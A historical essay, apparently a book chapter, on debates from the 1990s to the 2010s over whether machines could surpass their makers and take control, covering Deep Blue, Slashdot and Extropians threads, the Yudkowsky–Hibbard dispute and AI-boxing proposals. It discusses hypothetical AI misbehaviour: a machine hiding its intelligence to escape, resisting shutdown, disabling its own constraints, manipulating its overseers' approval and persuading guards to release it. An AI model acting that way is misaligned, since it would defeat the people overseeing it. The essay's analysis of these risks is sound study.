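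Deep Blue beat Kasparov in New York in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. It used the method of Samuel's checkers program on a far larger scale. At full speed it examined about 200 million positions a second, whereas IBM credited Kasparov with about three. In three minutes, a typical time for one tournament move, it could examine 36 billion. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so examining every sequence of seven half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) would take about 35⁷, or 64 billion, positions, which is more than Deep Blue could examine in that time.

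The machine could search much deeper by skipping replies that could not affect its choice. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level and is considering another, it can reject the second move as soon as it finds one reply that makes it losing, without examining the rest. If it looks at the best moves first, searching n half-moves ahead takes roughly 35 to the power of n/2 steps, which doubles the depth it can reach to between 13 and 14 half-moves. In practice Deep Blue looked about twelve half-moves ahead, and much further along lines in which one side had few choices.

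Deep Blue then scored each position by adding up weighted features. Its chips could recognise about 8,000 features, whereas Samuel's program had used 16 at a time. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and their colleagues at IBM set the weights partly by hand, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and partly with automatic tools that drew on grandmasters' games.

People supplied Deep Blue's search procedure, the features and much of the chess knowledge, yet nobody on the team, including Benjamin, could have beaten Kasparov over a match. The extra strength came from applying a rough judgement of chess positions billions of times, which no person can do. This settles the strict ability claim, as Samuel's own defeats had already done, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

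The commenter who replied with cranes and aeroplanes was attacking the general principle that a machine can never do a thing better than its inventor, and the comparison refutes it. The comparison doesn't show that thinking is like lifting, so a defender can say that intelligence is an exception, but must then explain why. It also doesn't affect the claim about aims, since a crane lifts more than its builders can but still lifts only what the operator wants.

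One defender did try to explain why. He accepted that a student may surpass a teacher by combining what several teachers taught him, but thought the student would then be only as smart as all the teachers together, unless he added a "human" ability to draw on random ideas from his own life. He wrote that machines would always lack this ability, but gave no argument for that prediction. He also seems not to have noticed that a machine as smart as all its teachers combined would be smarter than each of them. A contributor to AIList had made a similar remark in 1983 about the network itself, which he called slower than its members but smarter than any one of them.

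A commenter who signed as Adrian gave the best general reason for expecting machines to overtake their designers. He agreed that nobody can design a mind by picturing all its parts, because holding the whole design in your head would take at least as much brainpower as the finished machine has. He argued that people must therefore design the rules by which something else builds the lower levels. A designer working several levels up needs to keep only a small part of the whole in mind, so the result can exceed what he could have worked out directly. Adrian added that nature had produced intelligence through competition, without starting from any intelligence.

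This explains how a designer could be less capable than his design, but in 2000 there was little evidence that it would work for intelligence in general. Another commenter described an evolved sorting program that worked very well, although the researcher could not explain it in terms simpler than the program itself. The commenter gave no source, and sorting is a narrow task.

Ahknight also wrote that machines would not become smarter than people because people would revolt before letting it happen. This undermines his own claim, since people would have nothing to revolt against if such machines were impossible.

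### "Suddenly do something not programmed"

In 1983 a contributor to AIList called Jay proposed a definition of intelligence, which Laws (1983) printed in *AIList Digest V1 #53*. Under this definition, an intelligence acts, judges whether the results are better or worse, and changes its later actions to get more "goodness". A reader objected mildly that a flatworm would qualify, since it can learn a simple maze. The definition leaves open who decides what counts as better. According to the aims claim, a person will always decide this for a machine.

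A Slashdot commenter called hersh defended this view in the May 1999 thread. If someone built a system that people agreed was intelligent, he asked, "why would it suddenly do something not programmed?" An intelligent bricklaying robot, he suggested, might pick up a fallen brick and put it back on the wall. He also argued that a robot that acted as if people annoyed it would not sell, and that a toy that injured someone would soon be off the market. After fifty years of research, he added, it was still hard to keep a robot from falling down the stairs, and nobody knew how to tell a machine what the world was, let alone how to make it want to control the world.

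Others in the thread expected what hersh thought absurd. Lord Kano asked what would happen when a thinking machine became angry. He predicted that people would try to "kill" it, and that it would foresee this and prepare. He argued that any thinking entity would seek its freedom, as slaves always had. A reader called Denny suggested that an intelligent machine would first hide its intelligence while it looked for a way out, and wondered whether this explained what happened to his pocket calculators.

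Hersh has the better of this exchange. Lord Kano took a motive that evolution gave to people and assumed that intelligence alone would produce it in a machine. Someone in the thread objected that the machine might know nothing of death or self-preservation. Dan Kaminsky made the same objection on Slashdot the following year, writing that robots would not want sex. He also suspected that frightening talk about machines was a way for their makers to disown what the machines did. His suspicion about blame is reasonable, but a company can be entirely responsible for a system it cannot stop.

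The stronger replies did not assume that a machine could have wishes of its own. One reader of the 1999 thread had watched a television report about robots programmed to collect yellow pucks as efficiently as possible. Some became combative and others sneaky. If the report was accurate, fighting and sneaking were ways of getting more pucks, so in Samuel's terms they were subsidiary to an aim that people had specified. They are therefore consistent with the aims claim, even though nobody had told the robots to fight or sneak. The same applies to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose instructions a commenter recited in answer to Kaminsky in 2000. HAL was to carry a crew to Jupiter, keep the mission's purpose secret and finish the mission alone if the crew could not, and it kills most of the crew while carrying out those instructions.

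The commenter who told the story of the tanks also imagined a less dramatic case, in which a program learned how to send data across the internet. Under the usual rules, a computer treats lost data as a sign of congestion and slows down, which leaves room for everyone else. A computer that does not slow down gets more than its share. If the programmer rewarded the program only for moving its own data quickly, it could learn not to slow down, and it would then take capacity from other users without anyone having told it to.

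In 1999 a commenter called ShieldWolf, who said he had a degree in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, denied that any of this was mysterious. He wrote that programs often surprise their programmers, but that analysing the logs always shows how the behaviour followed from the rules. When someone objected that the work of analysing them grows too fast as systems become more complex, he agreed that it could become impractical and said he had only been denying that such surprises could explain consciousness. An explanation after the event may also come too late to be useful, as Wiener had argued about the bottle factory.

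Much of both threads was about consciousness and the soul. Several religious readers thought a machine could never be aware of itself because God had given human beings something no machine could have. Even if they were right, that would not rule out takeover. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anyone settling whether it was conscious, and "purpose" in the aims claim requires only a pattern in what a system does.

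Only one poster claimed to have seen evidence against the aims claim itself. Writing as 1337d00d, he told Kaminsky that he worked at an American national laboratory on tiny robots that would feed on scrap metal and build copies of themselves. Another reader doubted that a researcher there would choose that login name. 1337d00d said he had stopped believing that machines do only what a human programmed them to do when he came across Tierra, a real experiment by the biologist Thomas Ray. Ray had written a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory, and had arranged for the copying to go slightly wrong from time to time. Some of its descendants had only 45 instructions and could not copy themselves, so they reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray had not written these parasites, which makes Tierra good evidence that programs can develop behaviour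 nobody wrote. It is weak evidence that they can develop an aim nobody set, because Ray had set up a world in which whatever copied itself most would spread, and the parasites did that.

### The singularity on the Extropians list

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about it wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. Hanson (1998) explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list.

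In a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), nobody still argued that a machine could not exceed its makers. The participants disagreed about how fast machines would improve after surpassing them, and about whether people could know anything about the result.

The most explicit argument about speed came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen that month. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years, with people doing the research. Suppose that computers as capable as those people take over the work. They need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

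2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

after which, on paper, speed becomes infinite.

Hanson objected that putting more people on a problem had never sped up progress in this way. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers had not improved in proportion. He did not think anyone would expect progress to be twice as fast if the number of hardware researchers doubled the next year. In effect, the two men disagreed about how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Suppose, in the same sum, each doubling takes h times as much thought as the last, because the easy improvements come first. The doublings then take 2 years, 2 × (h/2) years, 2 × (h/2)² years, and so on. If h is less than 2, the total is finite and there is an explosion. If h is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, as before. If h is more than 2, progress slows down. Hanson's examples suggest h was well above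 1, but neither man had measured it.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback and did not think it a plausible forecast, since it left out improvements in the quality of thought. He believed that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and "a Manhattan Project" he could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years. Damien Sullivan doubted that anything so sudden would happen. He wrote that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, which had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. He also thought that companies were already superhuman, since a company could build a Boeing 747 though nobody fully understood one.

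Vinge was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, but the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hal Finney questioned whether superintelligent machines would be incomprehensible. He argued that a butterfly understands nothing about people but still avoids them, and so correctly predicts the one thing about them that matters to it.

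Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and gave up trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's own idea. He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that superhuman machines would bring big changes. Yudkowsky (1998) argued in *Re: Singularity* that this missed the point, because the singularity was a real event that would happen to the Earth and Vinge was only the person who had noticed it.

In the invited comments, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted something close to the aims claim. He argued that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, would have the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake. He thought it was wrong to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and choose a worthier goal. He could imagine a superintelligence whose only purpose was turning the universe into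 park benches, although he couldn't see why anyone would build one.

Yudkowsky cheerfully took the opposite view. He argued that if moral questions have true answers, a more intelligent being will be better at finding them, so people should focus on making the machine intelligent and leave its conclusions alone. He thought it dangerous to impose a fixed goal such as serving humans, because the machine might come to interpret the words differently. In March 1999, when the list was discussing whom to trust with such power, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI* that he would do nothing irrevocable without enough superintelligence to have reached "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He acknowledged that other people had to ask whether the result might depend on the starting point.

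That was the right question. Yudkowsky expected a wise machine and Lord Kano a rebellious one, but both assumed that enough intelligence brings its own aims, and neither explained how. A machine could understand every moral argument ever written and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky had admitted in his comment that he could be disastrously wrong if morality was merely a matter of preference, and he later became one of the best-known advocates of the view that he had been wrong.

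### Joy and Lanier

The book that Desp advertised in May 2000 was part of a wave of interest that Bill Joy had started a month earlier with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could all copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited harm. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

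Slashdot's readers were hard on him. A graduate student in AI wrote that he had cringed all the way through the essay and that a hundred monkeys could have produced it. Another reader thought regulation was hopeless because other countries would carry on, and that only better technology could protect people from technology. But a commenter called OdinsEye pointed out that many had misread the essay. He wrote that it described people handing over all their decisions to machines and then forgetting how to ask the questions, and that it did not depend on a machine uprising.

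He was referring to a passage that Joy had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The passage predicted that people would come to rely on machines' decisions because these brought better results, until society was too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would be suicidal. People would not give machines power deliberately or lose it in a revolt. Johnson and Kobler had feared much the same in 1962. None of the three claims in the programming objection addresses this danger, because people hand over control themselves, and the machines need to be better than people only at the decisions in question.

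Jaron Lanier, who had helped develop virtual reality, was the most prominent sceptic to answer this kind of writing. One reader of Desp's notice had quoted him calling it a myth that computers were becoming "alive" and capable of judgement. In *One Half of a Manifesto*, which the online magazine Edge published in 2000, he argued that people who expected superhuman machines were wrong to extrapolate from hardware, which was improving exponentially, because software remained brittle and large programs became harder to manage as they grew. He was more worried that people would lower their own standards to make computers seem intelligent.

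This is a much better argument than "never smarter", and close to the possibility that Vinge had ranked second. It rests on an observation about how people write software, so evidence can support or undermine it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied on Edge in 2001 that software was improving too. His example was speech recognition, where a program that recognised 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985 and one that recognised 100,000 cost $50 in 2000. Some of that gain came from faster hardware, and recognising words is a long way from understanding them, so the example is only a partial answer to Lanier. But his obstacle applies chiefly to programs that people write and maintain line by line, and would matter much less to a system that got its abilities from training.

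### A program that spread too far

The Slashdot threads contain little about how a machine might get access to anything. Lord Kano listed nuclear weapons, airlines and power grids as possible targets but did not say how a program would reach them. A reader alarmed by Kaminsky's shutdown-resistant systems hoped someone would have the foresight to fit a big red power switch.

One commenter argued in 1999 that confinement would work. He expected intelligence to come from evolved programs so large that nobody would know what they did or be able to steer them directly. But a program's artificial environment would be its whole universe, he wrote, and it could no more think its way outside than a person can picture a fourth dimension. Its owner could rearrange that universe like a child with an aquarium. Ray had taken a similar precaution with Tierra by writing its programs for an imaginary processor,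 so that their code would not run on a real one. The argument's weakness is that the environment is itself software, and it confines the program only if it works as its author intended.

There was already good evidence that widely used software did not. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small worm onto the internet, which then connected perhaps 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone running it. This one got in through flaws in mail and other network software, by guessing passwords, and by using connections between machines set up to accept each other's users without a password. A common estimate, little better than a guess, is that it reached about 6,000 computers.

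The owners of those computers had not authorised it, so the worm is a counterexample to the access claim as it stands. It also did something Morris had not planned. He wanted to avoid putting many copies on one machine, so each new copy checked whether the worm was already there. Administrators could have defeated this check by making every machine falsely report that it was, so Morris had one in seven new copies stay regardless. This would have been harmless if copies had arrived rarely, but they arrived constantly. A machine that received seventy would keep about ten on average, each using processor time and trying to spread further. Computers across the country slowed down or stopped.

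The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often the check would take place. According to the judgment, when he realised this, he and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. A big red switch would not have been much use either, because by then the program was running on thousands of machines with different owners.

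The worm had no intelligence and no aim except the one in its code. A program therefore needs neither to enter computers without permission and spread despite its author's attempt to stop it. A defender of the access claim could still argue, more narrowly, that a program can't break in unless a person has shown it how. Morris had found the flaws himself and written the instructions for exploiting them, so the worm was carrying out a person's plan. To refute the narrower claim, a program would have to find a way in that no person had shown it.

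## Obedience and containment on lists and blogs, 2001–2014

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right. By 2003 he argued almost the opposite, that a machine would pursue whatever its code specified, however intelligent it became, and that this was the danger. Many who warned of takeover now reasoned the same way. They accepted their opponents' premise that a program has no purposes except those its makers put into it, and asked how the makers could be sure what they had put in. Wiener had raised the same question in 1960 with stories of literal-minded magic, but now people argued over particular designs.

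People debated AI obedience and containment on SL4, a mailing list about the consequences of superhuman technology, and later on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

### A machine that values smiles

The longest of these disputes was with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected controlling intelligent machines by laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent lawyer would look for loopholes. He proposed giving the machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more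 intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it. He recognised that a machine told to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky saw another problem with Hibbard's machine. Hibbard's *SIAI critique* (2003) had attacked the institute's guidelines for safe AI, and Yudkowsky replied on SL4 that a happiness drug would meet the machine's goal, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work until it had the power to make them. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with microscopic pictures of smiling faces covering the galaxy.

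Hibbard thought this was absurd. He answered in 2003 that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that connected happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

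Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. Any program can do that by comparing the pixels of two pictures. But a picture doesn't come with a label saying whether it counts as a smile. The trainer labels some examples, and the learning procedure determines how the rest are labeled.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, counted the ways of extending a trainer's labels to new pictures. For example, a black-and-white picture of 2 × 2 pixels can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. Each form either counts as a smile or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels ten of the sixteen, 2⁶ = 64 of those ways still agree with every label and differ only on the six unlabeled pictures. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and a trainer can label almost none of them.

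Training works in practice, despite this count, because learning procedures are biased towards some ways of sorting over others. Yudkowsky argued that a procedure's bias may not match what the trainer wants, and that the mismatch may stay hidden until the machine meets cases unlike its examples. He illustrated this with a version of the tank story in which the network had learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks, though he admitted that the story might not be true. The trainers of Hibbard's machine couldn't teach it to reject microscopic smiling faces if nobody had thought of them. Once the machine could make vast numbers of these faces, its makers' frowns would hardly affect its score.

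Hibbard again answered reasonably that people also learn categories from a limited number of examples, yet agree on nearly all ordinary cases, and certainly agree that a microscopic picture is not a human being. He thought a machine would learn to classify things as people do if agreement with people reinforced its learning, and he had changed his proposal accordingly in 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the same problem would come back, with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of the tiny faces.

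Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, separated the two issues in a comment under *Magical Categories*. He argued that a superintelligent machine must be very good at forming abstract concepts, so it would not cover the world with happy faces because it had mistaken them for happy people. It could still cover the world with them if happy faces were its goal. Hibbard would then be right about what the machine knows, but people would be no safer. Here, saying that a machine "cares" about something means only that its choice of action depends on it. Suppose someone stored the sentence "the author wants to win" in the memory of the noughts-and-crosses program that scores a draw as highly as a win. The program would play as before, because it doesn't use the sentence to choose its moves.

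Hibbard later found a different fault in his idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that the machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still denied that it would make tiny smiling faces, but now considered the question moot. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposed a fix. The machine would model each person, show the modelled person a possible future, ask for a score between 0 and 1, and average the scores. The result depends on which version of the person answers, as these invented scores show.

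| Possible future | Average score from people as they are now | Average score from people as they would be in that future |
|---|---|---|
| Better health and more leisure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brain surgery that makes everyone ecstatic | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The machine chooses surgery if people in the future give the scores, but if people as they are now give them, it chooses health and leisure and can gain nothing by changing people later. This repair works only as well as the machine's models of people. If the modelled people were too easily pleased, the machine could still choose a future that real people would hate.

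By this time the two men's views were closer. In his book, Hibbard listed MIRI among his affiliations and credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about such dangers. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, recalled that a paper of his had won the Singularity Institute's prize for AI safety in 2012. He remained more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued that the institute's researchers were too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values, since people are good at learning what those close to them value.

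The smiling faces example belongs partly to the literal-obedience reply and partly to the learning reply. The machine does exactly what its scoring rule rewards, but nobody wrote the rule, which came from training on examples. A defender of the aims claim can correctly say that people chose the examples, but those people did not specify "in advance", as Samuel had required, that tiny pictures should count. The dispute exposed a gap in an argument for safety, but nobody had built such a machine, so the dispute gave no evidence that a real system would behave this way.

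### No ghost to rebel and none to help

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ghosts in the Machine*, addressed the opposite mistake. He wrote that one of the most common reactions to plans for a friendly AI was that an AI able to modify its own code would remove any constraints. He asked where the decision to remove them would come from, since there is no second mind behind the program to read its instructions and resent them. He argued that if programmers write a conscience and it makes the decisions, that conscience is the AI.

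One of his examples was a beginner's program for adding up the price of some apples and carrots. It printed the total before calculating it, so it always printed zero. The student protested that the right order was obvious and that the computer should have rearranged the instructions. He was imagining a reader inside the machine who would see what he meant and help, but no such reader exists. Lord Kano had made a similar mistake on Slashdot with his angry machine, which he imagined would understand what people meant and refuse to do it.

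Yudkowsky argued that a machine need not be as limited as its makers, and gave Deep Blue as an example. He had once made a mistake like the student's. In 2006 he told Hibbard that for some years he too had called a machine stupid whenever its results were far from what he wanted.

Samuel would have agreed with almost all of *Ghosts in the Machine*, but in his reply to Wiener he had concluded from the same premise that there was nothing to fear. Yudkowsky concluded that people had to get the instructions right, because nothing inside the machine would correct them afterwards.

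Samuel and Yudkowsky differed over whether people get a second chance. Samuel had made plenty of mistakes with his checkers program, but each led only to a bad game, after which he changed the program and started again. If people can always do this, a machine without a will is fairly reassuring even when its instructions are wrong. Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine that behaves well while it is weak and shows its fault only once nobody can stop it. Which of them is right depends on how capable machines become, how early their faults show, and whether people keep the means to correct them, none of which follows from the premise the two men shared.

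The essay was also a little too quick to dismiss the fear that an AI would remove its constraints. One commenter described a robot with a rule against using much force when it sees a person. If the robot can adjust its own vision and a person is blocking its task, it might adjust its vision until it no longer sees anyone, and then push. It would get rid of the constraint without any will or grudge, because the constraint is a separate part and the rest of the program does better without it. Yudkowsky's answer works for a machine in which the constraint and the aim are the same thing. He wanted to build that kind of machine, but nobody knew how to do it.

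### One machine or a whole economy

The ability claim still had supporters. Another commenter, a 30-year-old programmer, wrote that he had snorted when his brother told him the internet would soon be sentient. He worked with the same software that ran much of the web and could inspect the machine code, so he was sure no intelligence would emerge from it. He also doubted that a programmer like him could build a mind, since he could hardly write a calculator without bugs. He was probably right about the web software. But he assumed that someone would have to write the mind line by line, which Turing had meant to avoid with his child machine.

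A commenter called bambi raised a better objection. He accepted that machines might improve themselves but expected the improvement to run out, because programs can only be optimised so far and many search problems seem to have no general shortcut. Such limits rule out a machine that can solve every problem, but they don't imply that machines must stop at the human level. Deep Blue had already passed that level in chess without any general shortcut.

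In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson took up their old argument about speed on Overcoming Bias. Both assumed that machines would surpass their makers, but they disagreed about whether a single machine could also surpass everyone else. Yudkowsky thought one project might build a machine that improved its own ability to make improvements, and so pull far ahead within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected useful advances to come in many small pieces from many places and to spread as firms copied, bought and sold them. He argued that farming and industry had both transformed the world without giving any single farm or factory control of it.

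Much depends on how fast the leader improves compared with how long its rivals take to catch up. If the leader's ability doubles every d weeks and its rivals stay L weeks behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the rivals are eight weeks behind and ability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 5 per cent ahead. If ability doubles every week, the leader is 2⁸ = 256 times ahead. Hanson could reply that faster machines would also copy each other faster, so the lag would shrink along with the doubling time. Neither man could measure the lag or the doubling time, because the machines did not exist.

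EURISKO, the best real example of a program that improved itself, gave Yudkowsky only limited support. Douglas Lenat's program could revise its own rules of thumb, and in the early 1980s it designed a war-game fleet that won a national tournament against human players. Lenat credited the program with about 40 per cent of the win and himself with the rest. After that its improvements dwindled, like the reaction in Turing's atomic pile below critical size, because each one led on average to fewer than one further improvement. Yudkowsky thought a better program could average more than one.

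If Hanson was right, one machine in a basement was very unlikely to take over. People could still lose control to many machines that traded mainly with one another, so his argument bears more on how a takeover might happen than on whether it could.

### A machine that only advises

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He thought its researchers had neglected an obvious alternative to a machine that acts on its own. Google Maps considers many routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides where to go. Karnofsky suggested building powerful AI in the same way. It would calculate which action would best achieve some result, explain the action and its likely effects, and list other options. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would also carry out the action.

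The proposal directly addresses the literal-obedience reply. If someone asks a tool how to make people smile and it recommends filling the galaxy with tiny pictures, they can dismiss the answer and ask a better question, because the mistake does no harm until a person acts on it.

Yudkowsky answered the following month that people could not safely check a plan much cleverer than any they could make themselves. A driver can check that a route goes to the right town, but a plan for a new medical treatment might have thousands of steps and effects that nobody thinks to ask about. The machine would also have to choose which effects to mention, and to choose well it would already need to know what people care about. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom added that a powerful enough search for solutions might return one that satisfied the request in a way nobody intended. A reader of *Ghosts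 in the Machine* had put the worry more simply in 2008, writing that people would trust a clever machine because they were too lazy to think, and that a satellite navigator could already make someone drive into a lake.

These answers show that a tool could be dangerous, but it is still safer than an agent with the same faults, because a person has a chance to notice them. The weak point of Karnofsky's proposal was that people might not keep to it. Waiting for approval takes time, and Wiener had already seen that people buy fast machines for their speed. Karnofsky knew of the argument that rival teams would choose agents to get ahead, and replied that this would be a different problem from the one the institute was working on. It would indeed be a problem of competition, which neither a better design nor the fact that a machine follows its code would solve.

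### A machine in a sealed room

The access claim seemed easiest to defend by practical means. If a machine might be dangerous, its owners could keep it on a computer with no network connection and no robot arms, and talk to it only through a screen.

In a comment on *Ghosts in the Machine*, a reader called kevin asked how even a malevolent superintelligence, which would be "a software program on a computer", could take over the world if nobody gave it the means to make anything. Others replied that the machine might persuade someone to release it, use a network connection if it had one, or pay people to do physical work for it.

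The answer was given with more confidence than it deserved. It showed that being "a program on a computer" is no barrier in itself, since plenty of programs move money and send messages, but it didn't show that a machine could get through every step against people trying to stop it. In two role-plays in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and both of his guards agreed to let him out. That is evidence about two people and a human persuader, not about machines. Nobody in this period could yet point to an AI system that had found its own way out of confinement, as people could after the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

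One proposal in the thread was to give the machine a stored copy of the internet and let it answer only multiple-choice questions. This would have made persuasion much harder, because an answer chosen from four options carries only two bits of information, too little for a persuasive speech. But someone would first have to narrow the possible answers to four. The machine could help to choose between known treatments for a disease, but it could not describe a new one. Any extra freedom that made the machine more useful would also give it more influence over the people who read its answers.

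The commenter who brought up this design was more interested in the usual objection to it, that somebody else would build a machine without the restriction. That objection holds however secure the containment is, and he noticed that it applies to every other safety measure too, including friendliness. The only complete answer would be to build a friendly AI first and help it to "take over the world" so that nobody could build another kind. He hoped that if this was the plan, they would get it right.

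### Loosemore and the machine that doubts itself

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore of Wells College revived Hibbard's charge of contradiction and extended it to a family of scenarios. The title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drug. Loosemore wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it was odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

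Loosemore blamed what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machines in these stories reach a conclusion and then cannot consider that their reasoning has gone wrong, even when the people who built them say so. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know that its knowledge was incomplete, that it had cut its searches short and that its concepts had vague boundaries, so it could not treat its plan as beyond question.

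*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply on LessWrong, denied that the stories needed any such doctrine. The machine in them listens to the protests and understands that its makers now regard its goal as a mistake, but nobody has programmed it to do what its makers want. "Mistake" can mean two things here. The machine may be wrong about whether the drug will produce what its code counts as pleasure, in which case evidence can change its plan. Or its makers may have chosen the wrong thing to count. The protests are excellent evidence of this second mistake, but the machine can believe that its makers chose wrongly without changing its plan.

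Loosemore made a stronger argument when he asked why the makers would leave out a safeguard. They could add code that compared the machine's plans with their intentions and made it consult them before acting. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult people first would rewire their brains before doing so.

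If the rule really was to ask before doing anything, the machine would need permission for the rewiring too. The danger comes from making approval the machine's goal, since it can then look for easier ways to get it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) had imagined a wishing device with a button for users to press if they regretted the result. The device avoided outcomes in which anyone pressed the button, so when a user reached for it, a burning beam fell and killed him first. A rule to ask beforehand avoids that problem, but someone still has to define what counts as an action and as an honest description of a plan. Loosemore showed that disaster was not inevitable but left most of the design work undone.

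He went further and predicted that even the worst-designed machine would notice its own contradiction and rewrite itself to be safe. This again assumes a helpful ghost in the machine, separate from its code. A machine that finds a conflict between its code and its makers' wishes will resolve it in their favour only if something in the code leads it to.

Loosemore proposed instead a machine with no single explicit goal. Its many simple elements would adjust to one another until they satisfied as many weak constraints as possible, and its values would be spread through the whole system. He noted that nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of the logical kind his opponents described, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of the kind he proposed. The comparison supports his view that such minds can take context into account, but it gives less reason to trust their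 motives, since some people have done terrible things while understanding that others objected.

His design resembled a neural network far more than a list of written goals, and some of his opponents were beginning to forecast something similar. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow methods, which was not how anyone would build a machine with safety in mind from the start. In *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* (2015), a LessWrong user called kingmaker complained that Yudkowsky's essay ignored this kind of AI, in which people no longer design the finished system. Other readers replied that a trained program still executes its code. One added that people understand a program and everything it has learned even less well than the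 program alone, and saw this as a reason not to build a powerful AI that way. Another pointed out that people were already using these techniques, and asked whether MIRI should be campaigning to stop them.

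## Learned behaviour and the researchers' public dispute, 2012–2022

The kind of AI that kingmaker accused Yudkowsky of ignoring in 2015 had already been spreading for three years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto entered a program called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. According to NVIDIA's *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, AlexNet learned from about a million pictures in several days on two of the company's graphics chips and beat programs that experts had refined by hand for decades. Until then, people who made the learning reply had relied on small experiments, Turing's plans for a child machine and an unsourced story about tanks. Now they could cite learned systems that outperformed hand-written programs.

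### What people write and what training fills in

An artificial neural network is a long formula. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. In each successive layer, the network multiplies numbers by others called weights, adds the results and adjusts the sums. The last layer produces the output numbers, such as the probability that the picture shows a banana.

To train a network, people write or choose an architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), an objective (a formula that scores the outputs), data (examples, or a method of producing them) and a training procedure. The weights usually start as random numbers, and the training procedure changes them after each batch of examples.

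Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight, w, and predicts the result of a chess game from White's lead in pawns. Its prediction is w times that lead, where +1 means a win for White and −1 a loss. Currently, w is 0.1. White is two pawns ahead and goes on to win.

1. The network predicts 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the right answer was 1.
2. The objective is the square of the difference, (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Lower is better.
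3. The procedure works out how a small change in w would affect this error. With w at 0.101 the prediction would be 0.202 and the error about 0.6368, which is 0.0032 lower. The error therefore falls at a rate of 3.2 per unit added to w.
4. The procedure multiplies this rate by a small number that people choose, the learning rate, and moves w by the result. With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 0.1 + 0.01 × 3.2 = 0.132.

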